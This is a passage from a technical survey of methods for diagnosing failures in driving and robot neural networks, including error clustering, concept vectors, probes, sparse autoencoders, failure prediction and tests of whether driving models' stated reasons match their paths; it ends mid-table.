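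2. It rescales the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and computes the distance between every pair of images a and b, d(a, b) = √Σ(Hₐ − H_b)², where H is an image's heatmap for that layer and the sum runs over all its neurons.
3. Hierarchical clustering starts with every image in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. HUDD chooses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting hardly makes them tighter. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.
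4. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster and try to name the condition they share.
5. The engineers collect new, unlabelled images. HUDD assigns each to the cluster that contains the most similar failure, up to a quota. With the settings used in the study, the quota works out at about 30% of the number of failures in the cluster.
6. The engineers label the selected images. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, then continues training the network on the old and new images together.

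For the gaze network, some clusters contained eyes with a barely visible pupil, and others contained gazes close to the boundary between two directions. Another contained eyes looking straight ahead, for which the engineers had not defined a class. Fixing that failure required a ninth class rather than more images, because none of the network's eight classes was correct.

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six tasks: gaze direction, open or closed eyes, head pose, facial landmarks, traffic signs and whether a person wears eyeglasses. It produced 14 to 20 clusters for each task except facial landmarks, which had 71 because HUDD clustered seven parts of the face separately. If engineers looked at five images per cluster, they would inspect 1.5% of the gaze errors and 23% of the landmark errors.

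To measure cluster quality, Fahmy and colleagues used tasks with simulated images, for which they knew settings such as head angle and lighting. For gaze and head pose, every cluster had at least one setting that varied at most half as much within the cluster as across all the errors. For eye closure, 57% of the clusters did. They also listed "unsafe" values in advance, such as the boundaries between gaze directions, and counted a cluster as explained if one of its low-variance settings averaged close to an unsafe value. By this measure, HUDD explained 13 of 15 gaze clusters, 8 of 14 eye-closure clusters and 15 of 17 head-pose clusters.

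However, the definition of "close" was generous. The gaze boundaries are 45° apart, and an average counted as close if it was within 11.25° of one. Half of all possible angles meet this criterion, so an angle chosen at random would count as close half the time.

The images in the two unexplained head-pose clusters showed visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. Nobody had put teeth on the list of unsafe values, so here clustering suggested a cause that engineers had not thought to test.

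### Clustering images without opening the model

HUDD needs access to the network's neurons, which a carmaker may not have if it bought the network from a supplier. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SAFE, a method that doesn't need this access. SAFE passes each failed image through a different network, VGG16, already trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in a public photo collection. VGG16 turns the image into 512 numbers that describe its visual features, and SAFE compresses them to 256.

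SAFE then clusters the images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. An image with enough neighbours within a set distance becomes a core point, and core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, which can have any shape. DBSCAN labels images in sparse regions as noise and leaves them out of the clusters. SAFE sets the distance and the minimum number of neighbours from the data.

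SAFE took much less computing time than HUDD. Its feature extraction took at most three and a half minutes per task, whereas computing HUDD's heatmaps took up to 65 minutes. The table compares the two methods' clusters, using SAFE's median over ten trainings of the network. "Explained" means the same as in the HUDD study, and "covered" is the share of listed unsafe values that at least one cluster matched.

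| Task | Clusters (HUDD / SAFE) | Clusters explained (HUDD / SAFE) | Unsafe values covered (HUDD / SAFE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 16 / 25 | 86% / 86% | 71% / 92% |
| Open or closed eyes | 14 / 26 | 57% / 100% | 50% / 64% |
| Head pose | 17 / 24 | 88% / 90% | 60% / 80% |

These results cast doubt on the idea behind HUDD. SAFE uses only the list of images the failed network got wrong, yet its clusters score as well as HUDD's or better. This is probably because clusters of similar-looking images get high scores, and VGG16's features capture visual similarity well. The scores do not show whether the failed network used the features that the images share.

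SAFE did not always produce more clusters than HUDD. It divided a median of 822 eyeglasses errors into two clusters, while HUDD divided 838 into 14. These were real photographs with no simulator settings to check against, so the study cannot show whether SAFE merged errors with different causes or HUDD split errors with the same cause.

In 2023, Attaoui, Fahmy, Pastore and Briand compared 99 clustering pipelines that combined different image features, compression methods and clustering algorithms. The best pipeline again used features from a pretrained network and DBSCAN, but it compressed the features with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. This pipeline's clusters almost always contained a single failure scenario, even when that scenario was rare among the failures.

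Failures in road scenes would probably be harder to group. The images in the SAFE study were cropped to a face, an eye or a traffic sign, which Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge may have made the task easier. In a full street photograph, a distant pedestrian takes up very little of the image, so clusters might reflect the weather or the buildings rather than the pedestrian.

### Turning clusters into rules

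Engineers who inspect a cluster may notice that every driver has turned her head but overlook the angle of the light. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with SEDE, which describes a cluster in terms of simulator settings. SEDE starts with HUDD's clusters of real photographs and runs three searches for each cluster, using genetic algorithms that repeatedly combine and alter the most promising settings.

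- The first search generates varied images whose heatmaps fall within the cluster. An image belongs if it is no farther from the cluster's most central photograph than the cluster's own most distant member is.
- The second looks for an image close to each of these that also belongs to the cluster and makes the network fail.
- The third looks for an image as close as possible to each failure that the network gets right.

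A rule-learning algorithm then finds the settings that separate the failures from the successes. In one example, the rule predicts an error whenever the driver turns her head more than 50.34° to one side, which leaves one eye barely visible. A rule like this approximates the boundary of the failure class, so a safety team can estimate how often drivers cross it.

The third search is SEDE's main advance over HUDD and SAFE, which cluster only failures. If most of the failed images show blue eyes but so do the nearby successes, eye colour probably isn't the cause. The learned rule omits any setting with the same range in failures and successes, but SEDE partly undoes this safeguard by adding those settings back at the end, limited to their range among the failures. The finished description therefore includes both conditions that distinguish failures from successes and conditions that happen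 to hold throughout the cluster.

Fahmy and colleagues applied SEDE to two head-pose networks and one landmark network. Accuracy fell by up to 80% in the regions described by SEDE's rules, and retraining on simulated images from those regions improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. SEDE could not reproduce four of HUDD's 31 clusters in the simulator. It found no failing images for a fifth, possibly because jewellery caused those failures and the simulator does not draw jewellery. The photographs used to test the head-pose networks all showed one person, so some clusters may reflect that person's face. The three searches together took an average of 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the more detailed one.

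### Describing failures in words

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) use a multimodal language model, which takes in images as well as text, to infer a likely cause for each recorded robot failure. They then group failures whose causes have similar descriptions. This method needs no simulator and gives each group a readable name.

The names are hypotheses, because the language model receives the robot's camera recordings but no information about what determined the failed network's output. Given the invented detector's misses, it might label each one "pedestrian in dark clothing", since that is a familiar reason for overlooking someone. The misses would then form a neat group with a clear but incorrect name. With HUDD and SAFE, engineers guess the cause after the clustering, but here the model's guesses determine the clusters, so a consistent cluster is not evidence that the guess is right.

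### From looking alike to sharing a cause

Attaoui and colleagues say that SAFE does not automatically determine the cause of the failures. An engineer has to infer it from the images, and a cluster of similar images usually has several things in common. SEDE assumes that all the images in a HUDD cluster share the same triggering conditions.

An engineer who looks only at failures can mistake a common condition for a cause. Suppose four of the five pedestrians missed by the invented detector wore dark coats. The engineer might name the cluster "dark coats" and conclude that dark clothing caused the misses. But if 76 of the 95 detected pedestrians also wore dark coats, the share is 80% in both groups, so the coats don't explain the misses. The groups do differ in location, since all of the detected pedestrians stood at a crosswalk and none of the missed ones did. The engineer could easily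 overlook this when looking only at the misses, because what they share is the absence of a crosswalk.

Comparing failures with successes would rule out the coats, but it could not separate the effect of paint from that of street lighting if every crosswalk was lit. Separating them requires an intervention, such as adding paint without changing the lighting. Making the same edit in all five missed scenes also tests whether the failures share a cause. If adding paint leads to a detection in four scenes but not in the fifth, the failures in the cluster have at least two causes.

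Attaoui and colleagues tested whether people could identify what the images in a cluster had in common. They showed 19 doctoral students random samples from clusters and asked them to choose from a list of descriptions. The students were right 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen, although the differences could be due to chance. The list contained the expected answers, which came from the same unsafe values as before. Engineers in a real investigation have no such list, and recognising a shared head angle does not establish that it caused the errors.

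In a better test, researchers would include some randomly drawn groups of failures without telling the participants. If engineers named these as confidently as the real clusters, the names would mean little. The engineers could also use each name to predict which new images the network will fail on before running it. To test the whole method, researchers could train a network to depend on a known cue and check whether the clustering leads engineers to that cue. Others have similarly inserted known faults into driving software.

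### Causes that never form a cluster

Clustering can miss failures that occur only once or twice. DBSCAN usually treats them as noise. In an example from Attaoui and colleagues, ten images with the eye in an unusual position form a cluster only if the minimum cluster size is ten or less. They consider a higher minimum unlikely in practice, but a cause with three examples could still be treated as noise. HUDD assigns every failure to a cluster, but engineers who inspect only five images from that cluster may never see an isolated failure. Fahmy and colleagues acknowledge that HUDD can produce "spurious" clusters of dissimilar images with no clear common cause.

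The size of a cluster doesn't reflect how much harm its failures could do, so engineers should check the discarded images individually, starting with those where the error would be most dangerous. They can also search for more examples of an isolated failure, or generate them in a simulator, before deciding it was a one-off.

Clustering can only group errors that have been identified, which requires someone to label what was actually in each image. A vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian but passes safely may record nothing unusual, so the error may never be included. Even a labelled test set can contain very few cases of a dangerous condition. In the simulator used for the gaze task, heads turned fully to one side were rare, so a network could fail on them and still have high average accuracy.

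SAFE's retraining step can preserve this blind spot. It selects new images close to known failures and, by design, leaves out images showing causes of failure that were absent from the test set, because adding them would not improve the test result. A team could counter this by labelling a random sample of ordinary driving, including scenes where nothing seemed to go wrong, and by checking scenes where the camera and another sensor disagreed.

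### Why retraining gains are weak evidence of a cause

Retraining on images chosen through clusters improved all six networks. Adding almost any relevant images can help, so this improvement alone does not confirm that the clusters had identified the causes. Fahmy and colleagues therefore also retrained the networks on randomly selected images, keeping the number to label the same as for HUDD. One version used all of these images, and the other used only those the network got wrong. The table gives the better of the two results, with accuracy in per cent.

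| Task | Before retraining | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 | 96.74 |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 | 96.29 |
| Head pose | 44.07 | 66.73 | 68.13 | 69.58 |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99 | 73.83 | 75.23 | 79.17 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65 | 92.73 | 93.03 | 93.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12 | 96.67 | 97.04 | 97.14 |

HUDD's largest gain was 30.24 points, for facial landmarks, but randomly chosen images gave a gain of 28.84 points. In four of the six tasks, the gain from random images was more than 90% as large as HUDD's. For head pose and landmarks, the new images showed two faces that were not among the six in the original training set, so any selection from them would have exposed the network to a wider range of faces, whether or not the clusters were meaningful.

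HUDD beat random selection by 0.30 to 2.08 points. SAFE's lead was larger, up to 5.34 points for landmarks, but in that case SAFE used 659 new images while HUDD and random selection used 502, so some of its lead may come from the extra data.

Both methods also had an advantage over random selection. They clustered errors from the test set, chose new images that resembled those errors, and then measured accuracy on the same test set. Part of their lead may therefore come from a better fit to that set. A fair comparison would use fresh test images and the same number of labelled images for each method. It would also include the error rate for each cluster's condition, because overall accuracy can rise even if a rare failure happens just as often.

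The engineers could retrain three copies of the invented detector from the same starting weights, each with 500 extra photographs. The first copy would get random street scenes, the second people in dark coats at crosswalks, and the third people in light coats away from crosswalks. They would then test all three on new photographs of people in dark coats away from crosswalks. If only the third copy improved substantially, and did so again when they repeated the training, the engineers would have good evidence that the original training set contained too few people away from crosswalks. If all three improved equally, the engineers could not tell from the gain which cause was right.

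## Concepts and internal features

HUDD grouped failures by what happened inside the network, but engineers still had to work out from the pictures what each group had in common. Concept methods start with a property that people can name, such as "on a crosswalk", and look for it in the network's activations, the numbers that its neurons output for a given image. A layer with m neurons produces a list h of m activations, which is a point in m-dimensional space. If the points for images with the property tend to lie on one side of that space, a direction in the space corresponds to the property.

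### Testing with concept vectors

The best-known method of this kind is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. The engineer collects example images of a concept, such as crosswalk paint, and a set of random images. A few dozen examples can be enough.
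2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations h at one layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector v has length 1, stands at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's examples.
4. For each image of the class under study, it computes how fast the class score y rises as h moves in the direction of v. This is the sensitivity, S = ∇y(h) · v.
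5. The TCAV score is the share of these images for which S is positive.

Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that compares the scores with those of vectors trained on random images alone.

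Suppose the invented detector has a layer with three neurons: p for a person, c for crosswalk paint and d for a dark coat. Each outputs 0 or 1, and the later layers compute

s = 0.10 + 0.30p + 0.20c + 0.20pc

This formula gives the four scores in the original table. In the missed scene, p is 1 and c is 0, so the score rises at a rate of 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 as c increases. This sensitivity shows that the score depends on paint in that scene, even though the paint's Shapley value there was zero, but engineers can find it only if they think to collect pictures of crosswalks. The TCAV score for paint is 1 because the sensitivity is positive for every pedestrian. The TCAV score for "person" is also 1. Because TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity and not its size, it cannot show whether paint or "person" matters more.

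To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on them, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks, while for cucumbers the picture's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable.

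### Readable, used and controlling

A linear probe is a simpler tool that predicts a property z from the activations:

ẑ = w · h + b

Training chooses w and b to minimise Σ(z − ẑ)² + λ‖w‖², where λ sets the penalty for large weights. For a yes-or-no property, the probe usually converts the result into a probability. If the probe works on new images, the property can be read from the activations. Claims that the network uses the property, or that changing it would change the robot's action, need separate evidence.

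| Claim | Test | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: the activations reveal the property | Train a probe and try it on new images | Guessing from how common the property is |
| Used: the output depends on the property in normal operation | Remove the property from the activations, or swap in its value from another run | Removing or swapping something unrelated |
| Controlling: changing the property changes the action in the expected way | Set the property to a chosen value while the robot runs | Changing a random direction by the same amount |

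In the invented detector, a probe can read the dark coat perfectly from neuron d. But d does not appear in the formula for s, so removing it leaves every score unchanged. An engineer who saw only the probe's result might blame the coat for the miss, even though the detector does not use it.

TCAV can be wrong in the same way, even though it measures sensitivity. If most of the example pictures of dark coats come from city crosswalks, the concept vector points partly towards crosswalk paint, for example v = (0, 0.6, 0.8) for the neurons p, c and d. The sensitivity is then 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 for every pedestrian, and "dark coat" gets a TCAV score of 1. Repeating the training with new random images does not help, because the bias is in the coat pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which shows how easily a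 concept vector picks up associated things.

A probe can read information from a robot model's activations even when the model makes little use of it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five vision-language-action models (VLAs), mainly on simulated tasks, and found that linear probes could easily read the instruction from the activations. They tested one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm. On the Object tasks, it succeeded in 96% of runs with an empty instruction, compared with 99% with the proper one. On the Goal tasks, where the scene alone does not settle what to do, its success rate fell from 99% to 12%. The model therefore used the instruction in the Goal tasks and largely ignored it in the Object tasks, although a probe could read it in both.

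### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV only find what somebody looks for. Looking at single neurons does not solve this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and one property can be spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to separate the properties without a list of concepts. Unlike the autoencoders in failure monitors, it usually expands the activations into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input:

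fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b′ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction in the activation space, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second penalises having many features active at once. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

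SAE training is unsupervised and gives the features no obvious meanings, as *RAVEL* (2024) notes of SAEs in language models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats each interpretation of a feature as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE's features capture the information a robot needs. Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5, a successor to π0, with an SAE's reconstructions. When they averaged the activations over the model's 50 action tokens before reconstructing them, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction explained more than 95% of the variance. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. π0.5 performed much better with an SAE that processed each token separately.

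### Steering a robot through its features

Engineers can test whether a feature controls a robot's behaviour by clamping the feature, which means holding it at a high value while the robot runs. Grant and colleagues report that Häon and colleagues (2025) changed a robot's speed and lifting height by clamping neurons, and that Swann and colleagues (2026) used SAE features of π0.5 to influence which object a real robot arm chose when it had no instruction.

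Swann and colleagues also concluded that most SAE features in VLAs are memorised, meaning that they respond only to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) attributes this finding to Swann and colleagues' procedure, which averaged all the tokens of a frame and had people name the features by inspection.

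Ahmed and colleagues' system, MIND, trains its SAE on separate tokens and names features by a fixed rule. They draw up a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". For each feature and concept they then compute

precision = |F ∩ C| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ C| / |C|

where F is the set of activations on which the feature fires and C is the set on which the concept is true. Among the concepts that exceed a minimum on both measures, the feature takes the one with the highest recall. The name counts as confirmed only if it passes the same minimums on episodes that played no part in choosing it.

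Ahmed and colleagues tested features for 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA. For 12 of them, clamping a single feature made the arm move the expected way in 92–100% of steps, up from 0–25%. Clamping random features by the same amount did not steer the arm. This is good evidence that the features can control the arm, but weaker evidence that the robot uses them the same way in normal operation, because clamping holds a feature at a fixed multiple of its highest recorded value at every step.

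Grant and colleagues replaced whole activations instead of single features. They recorded a model's activations while a robot did task A, then wrote them into the model while it faced the scene and instruction for task B. π0.5 followed the path for task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, SmolVLA in 52.1% of its episodes, and GR00T N1.5 in 57.0%. In tests with a real UR10e arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even when there was nothing there to grasp.

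One study concludes that vision-language-action (VLA) models replay movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why moving an object a few centimetres can make them fail. Its injection experiments do not fully establish this. The main test on π0.5 overwrote two late layers with recorded activations at every action token. By that stage, even a model that located objects perfectly would already have turned the object's position into a movement, so replaying the activations would send the robot to the old place. π0.5's actual failures after small shifts of the object are better evidence that it does not adapt.

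### Blocking and masking in VLA-Trace

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, combine measurements of a model's activations with tests of what its actions depend on. They begin with centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which measures whether two sets of activations treat the same inputs as similar:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X and Y contains the centred activations for one input. Fine-tuning for robot control mainly changed the text activations in π0.5 and the image activations in OpenVLA. These changes do not show what information the models use.

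Shi and colleagues blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens to test whether the model used the information passed between them. The table gives the average percentage success rate across four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| What the action tokens could not attend to | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 96.9 | 70.5 |
| Image | 1.0 | 23.4 |
| All text | 83.1 | 0.0 |

π0.5 seems to rely on the image and OpenVLA on both, but "all text" includes the fixed template around OpenVLA's instruction. The zero therefore does not show that OpenVLA depends on what the instruction means.

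Another result shows that blocking a pathway can make a model seem more dependent on an input than it is. In π0.5, image and text tokens normally exchange information before the model generates an action. Blocking that exchange reduced success on LIBERO-10, a group of ten longer tasks, from 93.5% to zero. But when Shi and colleagues also hid the text from the action tokens, success rose to 71.5%, although the instruction should then have had no route to the action. The first block had probably created abnormal text activations that disrupted the model's actions. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures under blocking with natural ones.

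They also masked parts of the camera image by filling them with a background colour, blacking them out, or turning them into a coarse mosaic. The table gives the average drop in success rate for each method, in that order, in percentage points.

| Masked region | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76 / 46 / 29 | 48 / 16 / 14 | 60 / 47 / 18 |
| Gripper | 53 / 7 / 12 | 52 / 9 / 35 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
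| Whole robot | 56 / 14 / 19 | 69 / 66 / 67 | 18 / 9 / 4 |
| Background | – / 25 / 8 | – / 30 / 3 | – / 27 / 5 |

The type of mask can matter as much as the region it covers. Filling the gripper with background colour lowered π0.5's score by 53 points, but blacking it out lowered the score by only 7, perhaps because a black shape still shows where the gripper is. An engineer who tried only one mask could conclude that the gripper matters a lot or very little, depending on which mask they chose.

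OpenVLA almost never succeeded when the whole robot was hidden. It receives only the current image and the instruction, so the image is its only source of information about the arm's position. Its dependence on seeing the robot therefore need not be a spurious cue, although Shi and colleagues interpret such results as dependence on visual shortcuts. The drop in success from masking the background is more likely to reflect a spurious cue, but the background includes surfaces that the robot may need to see.

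### Where language affects the action

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, a study from October 2026, looked for the layers through which language influences the action. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that were not in the scene, and deleting the instruction. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with activation patching, which restores the activation from the original run at one layer of the altered run:

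effect = M(altered run with the original activation restored) − M(altered run)

M is the model's error in predicting the demonstrated movement. Each layer needs its own run, so they first used a cheaper approximation called attribution patching:

effect ≈ (h_original − h_altered) · ∇M

By this approximation, reversing a direction had the largest effects in the early layers of both models, while naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had a large effect on the action but hardly changed the activations as measured by CKA. Small changes in activations can therefore have large effects, which is another reason not to infer from CKA what information a model uses.

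The approximation closely matched activation patching for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09), and for reversed directions the two methods gave effects of opposite sign. Like a gradient map, the approximation can fail because it assumes that the output keeps changing at its present rate. A team that skipped activation patching could look for π0.5's problem in the wrong layer.

M compares every prediction with the original demonstration, so the study can show that language affects the action, but it can't show whether the effect is appropriate. If "left" becomes "right" in the instruction, the error can increase both for a robot that correctly goes right and for one whose action is merely disrupted. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest distinguishing these cases by letting the robot carry out the altered instruction.

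### Features that predict failure

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) looked for SAE features that warn of a failure while the robot can still recover. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10, and it succeeded in 51.6% of runs. They then used a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the average strength of the features over the last 40 steps.

A warning is useful only if it comes in time. Rogers and colleagues restored saved states of the simulator and let the robot continue four times from each. They placed the point of no return where at most 10% of continuations succeeded from then on. Before that point, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.71 with SAE features and 0.65 with the raw activations, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The alarm threshold involved a difficult trade-off:

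| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Median warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Much of this predictive power may come from recognising the task. Success rates ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks, so a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 runs. The features also came from the model's first layer and were averaged over the image, so they may reflect what the scene looks like rather than anything the model has computed about whether the run will succeed.

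The same problem affects individual features. For each feature, Rogers and colleagues examined the 30 runs in which it was strongest. For four features, 29 of those 30 runs failed. But for three of the four, all 30 runs came from one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, which OpenVLA failed 88% of the time anyway. The fourth, feature 480, covered four tasks and was strong when the robot stood nearly still beside its target, so it may only indicate that the robot is stuck.

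Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what happened when each feature became active. They then tested whether another model could use the description to identify new clips in which that feature was highly active. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the descriptions came from other features. But the description of feature 850, an open gripper approaching a pot, scored 0.42, worse than chance. Because a plausible label can be wrong, they treat individual labels as hypotheses. They also treat the features as markers of failure rather than causes.

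MIND reports an AUROC of 0.991 on π0.5, compared with 0.988 for the full activations, and half as many false alarms. This is much higher than 0.71, but the two figures are not comparable. MIND counts a failure from the moment the robot drops the object for the last time or falls behind schedule, and detecting a failure in progress is easier than predicting one. MIND also explains its alarms by dividing the alarm score among the named features, which is exact because the score is a weighted sum. This shows which features raised the alarm, but a feature can do so without having caused the failure.

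### How far the methods can answer their critics

Ahmed and colleagues' best reply is that many of these weaknesses come from how researchers build and test their tools, and that better procedures can correct them. An SAE can learn a feature before anybody has thought of the concept, tests on new episodes can show that a feature was misnamed, and clamping a feature can show whether it affects the action. They also argue that looking inside the model can distinguish causes that look identical from outside. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the robot may have misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the feature "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, they conclude that the robot closed the gripper too early.

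This reply is persuasive about general features and control, but less so about causes. MIND's monitor uses only features that match its list of concepts, so it can fail to name a cause that is missing from the list, even if the SAE has a feature for it. In the gripper example, the inactive "gripper near bowl" feature shows that the model did not represent the gripper as near the bowl. The model could still have estimated the distance incorrectly in a way that no named feature captures.

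The evidence from real robots is also limited. Grant and colleagues confirmed their injection results on a physical arm, and Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND on a physical arm running π0.5. But the 12 successful motion concepts came from simulated OpenVLA runs, and Rogers and colleagues worked only in simulation. Identifying their point of no return requires restoring the exact state of the scene, which engineers cannot do after a real crash.

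To test whether a feature caused a failure, engineers could replay the failed run in a simulator and change only that feature to its value from a comparable successful run. If the robot then succeeded, and changing other features by the same amount did not help, they would have good evidence that the feature's value contributed to the failure. For the invented detector, this means setting neuron c to 1 in the missed scene, which raises the score from 0.40 to 0.80. The engineers would still have to edit the photograph to find out what activates c, since white stripes on a lorry might activate it as well as a crosswalk. If the detector missed someone on a worn crosswalk, a c value of 0 would mean that the earlier layers had not detected the paint, while a value of 1 would suggest a fault in the later layers.

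## Reasons written by driving and robot models

Many driving VLAs write a sentence such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk" before they output a path. If these stated reasons were faithful, an engineer could read the cause of a failure in the log. Engineers also use separate vision-language models to explain a robot's failures from recordings. When a model gives reasons for its own action, engineers need evidence that the reasons are faithful. An outside model played no part in the action, so they need evidence that its diagnosis is correct. It usually makes that diagnosis without access to the robot system's weights or activations.

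### Editing a driving model's reasons

One way to test a stated reason is to change it and see whether the path changes too. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, a 2026 study from the South Korean university KAIST, tested four driving models this way. AutoVLA writes the text first, then takes it as input when generating the path as a series of action tokens. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 each write one sentence, and a separate action network then produces the path from the language model's internal state. ORION gives its planner a learned summary rather than the text itself.

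The KAIST team used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a driving dataset with language annotations, and 349 from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV. The test had four steps:

1. Let the model write its reasons and output a path as usual.
2. Edit the reasons, keep the images and the vehicle's recent motion the same, and have the model produce a new path.
3. Measure D, the average distance between the new path and the original.
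4. Repeat this with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and subtract its effect: Δ = D(edit) − D(paraphrase).

The subtraction is needed because a model may react to any new wording. Three of the edits changed the stated decision by having a language model rewrite it (for example, "left" became "right"), negating it with a template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene. Two other edits removed the content by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The table gives the average Δ in metres. The last column is the shift when the team blanked the cameras.

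| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
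| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to removing the text than to changing its content. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasons had little effect, but each of the three changes to the decision moved its path by about half a metre or more. Alpamayo-R1 reacted to a rewritten decision but barely to a negated one, which is odd if it was using the meaning of the text.

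The largest effect of content, 0.64 metres for Alpamayo-1.5, was 19.46% of the effect of blanking its cameras. The KAIST team concludes that these models' reasons are only weakly coupled to their driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that interventions on the reasons of two of these models in VLADriveBench, a simulator benchmark, showed that Alpamayo-1.5's reasons affect its actions and ORION's do not. These results fit the pattern in the table.

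### Blank cameras as a yardstick

Blanking the cameras is a harsh standard of comparison for rewriting a sentence, because it removes the lanes, traffic and signals all at once and leaves an input unlike anything in training. Rewriting a sentence changes one decision, and almost any single change would look small beside a total loss of vision.

The coupling looks stronger when compared with the effect of removing a single object. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path about as far as removing a bus moved Alpamayo 1's in the experiment by Panda and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the model versions, images and procedures differ, but it shows how much the impression of "weak" coupling depends on what the effect is compared with. Rewriting the decision also moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.09 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane.

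The KAIST team also corrected only one of the ratio's two parts. It subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of each text edit, but it subtracted nothing comparable, such as the effect of a harmless image change, from the effect of blanking.

An edited reason also usually contradicts the images. If the cameras show an open road and the inserted text calls for a stop, a well-trained model might reasonably give more weight to the images. The text could still have more influence in ordinary driving, when it agrees with the images. Conversely, a shift of 0.64 metres does not show that the car carried out the new decision, because D measures only how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the stated direction.

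These objections apply mainly to the Alpamayo models. They do little to weaken the finding that deleting text matters more than changing its content in AutoVLA and ORION, because that finding comes from comparing two text edits and doesn't depend on the cameras.

### Left and right on a curved road

The KAIST team also checked whether unedited reasons matched the accompanying paths. For scenes in which a model stated a move to the left or right, the team looked at which side the path ended on.

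| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
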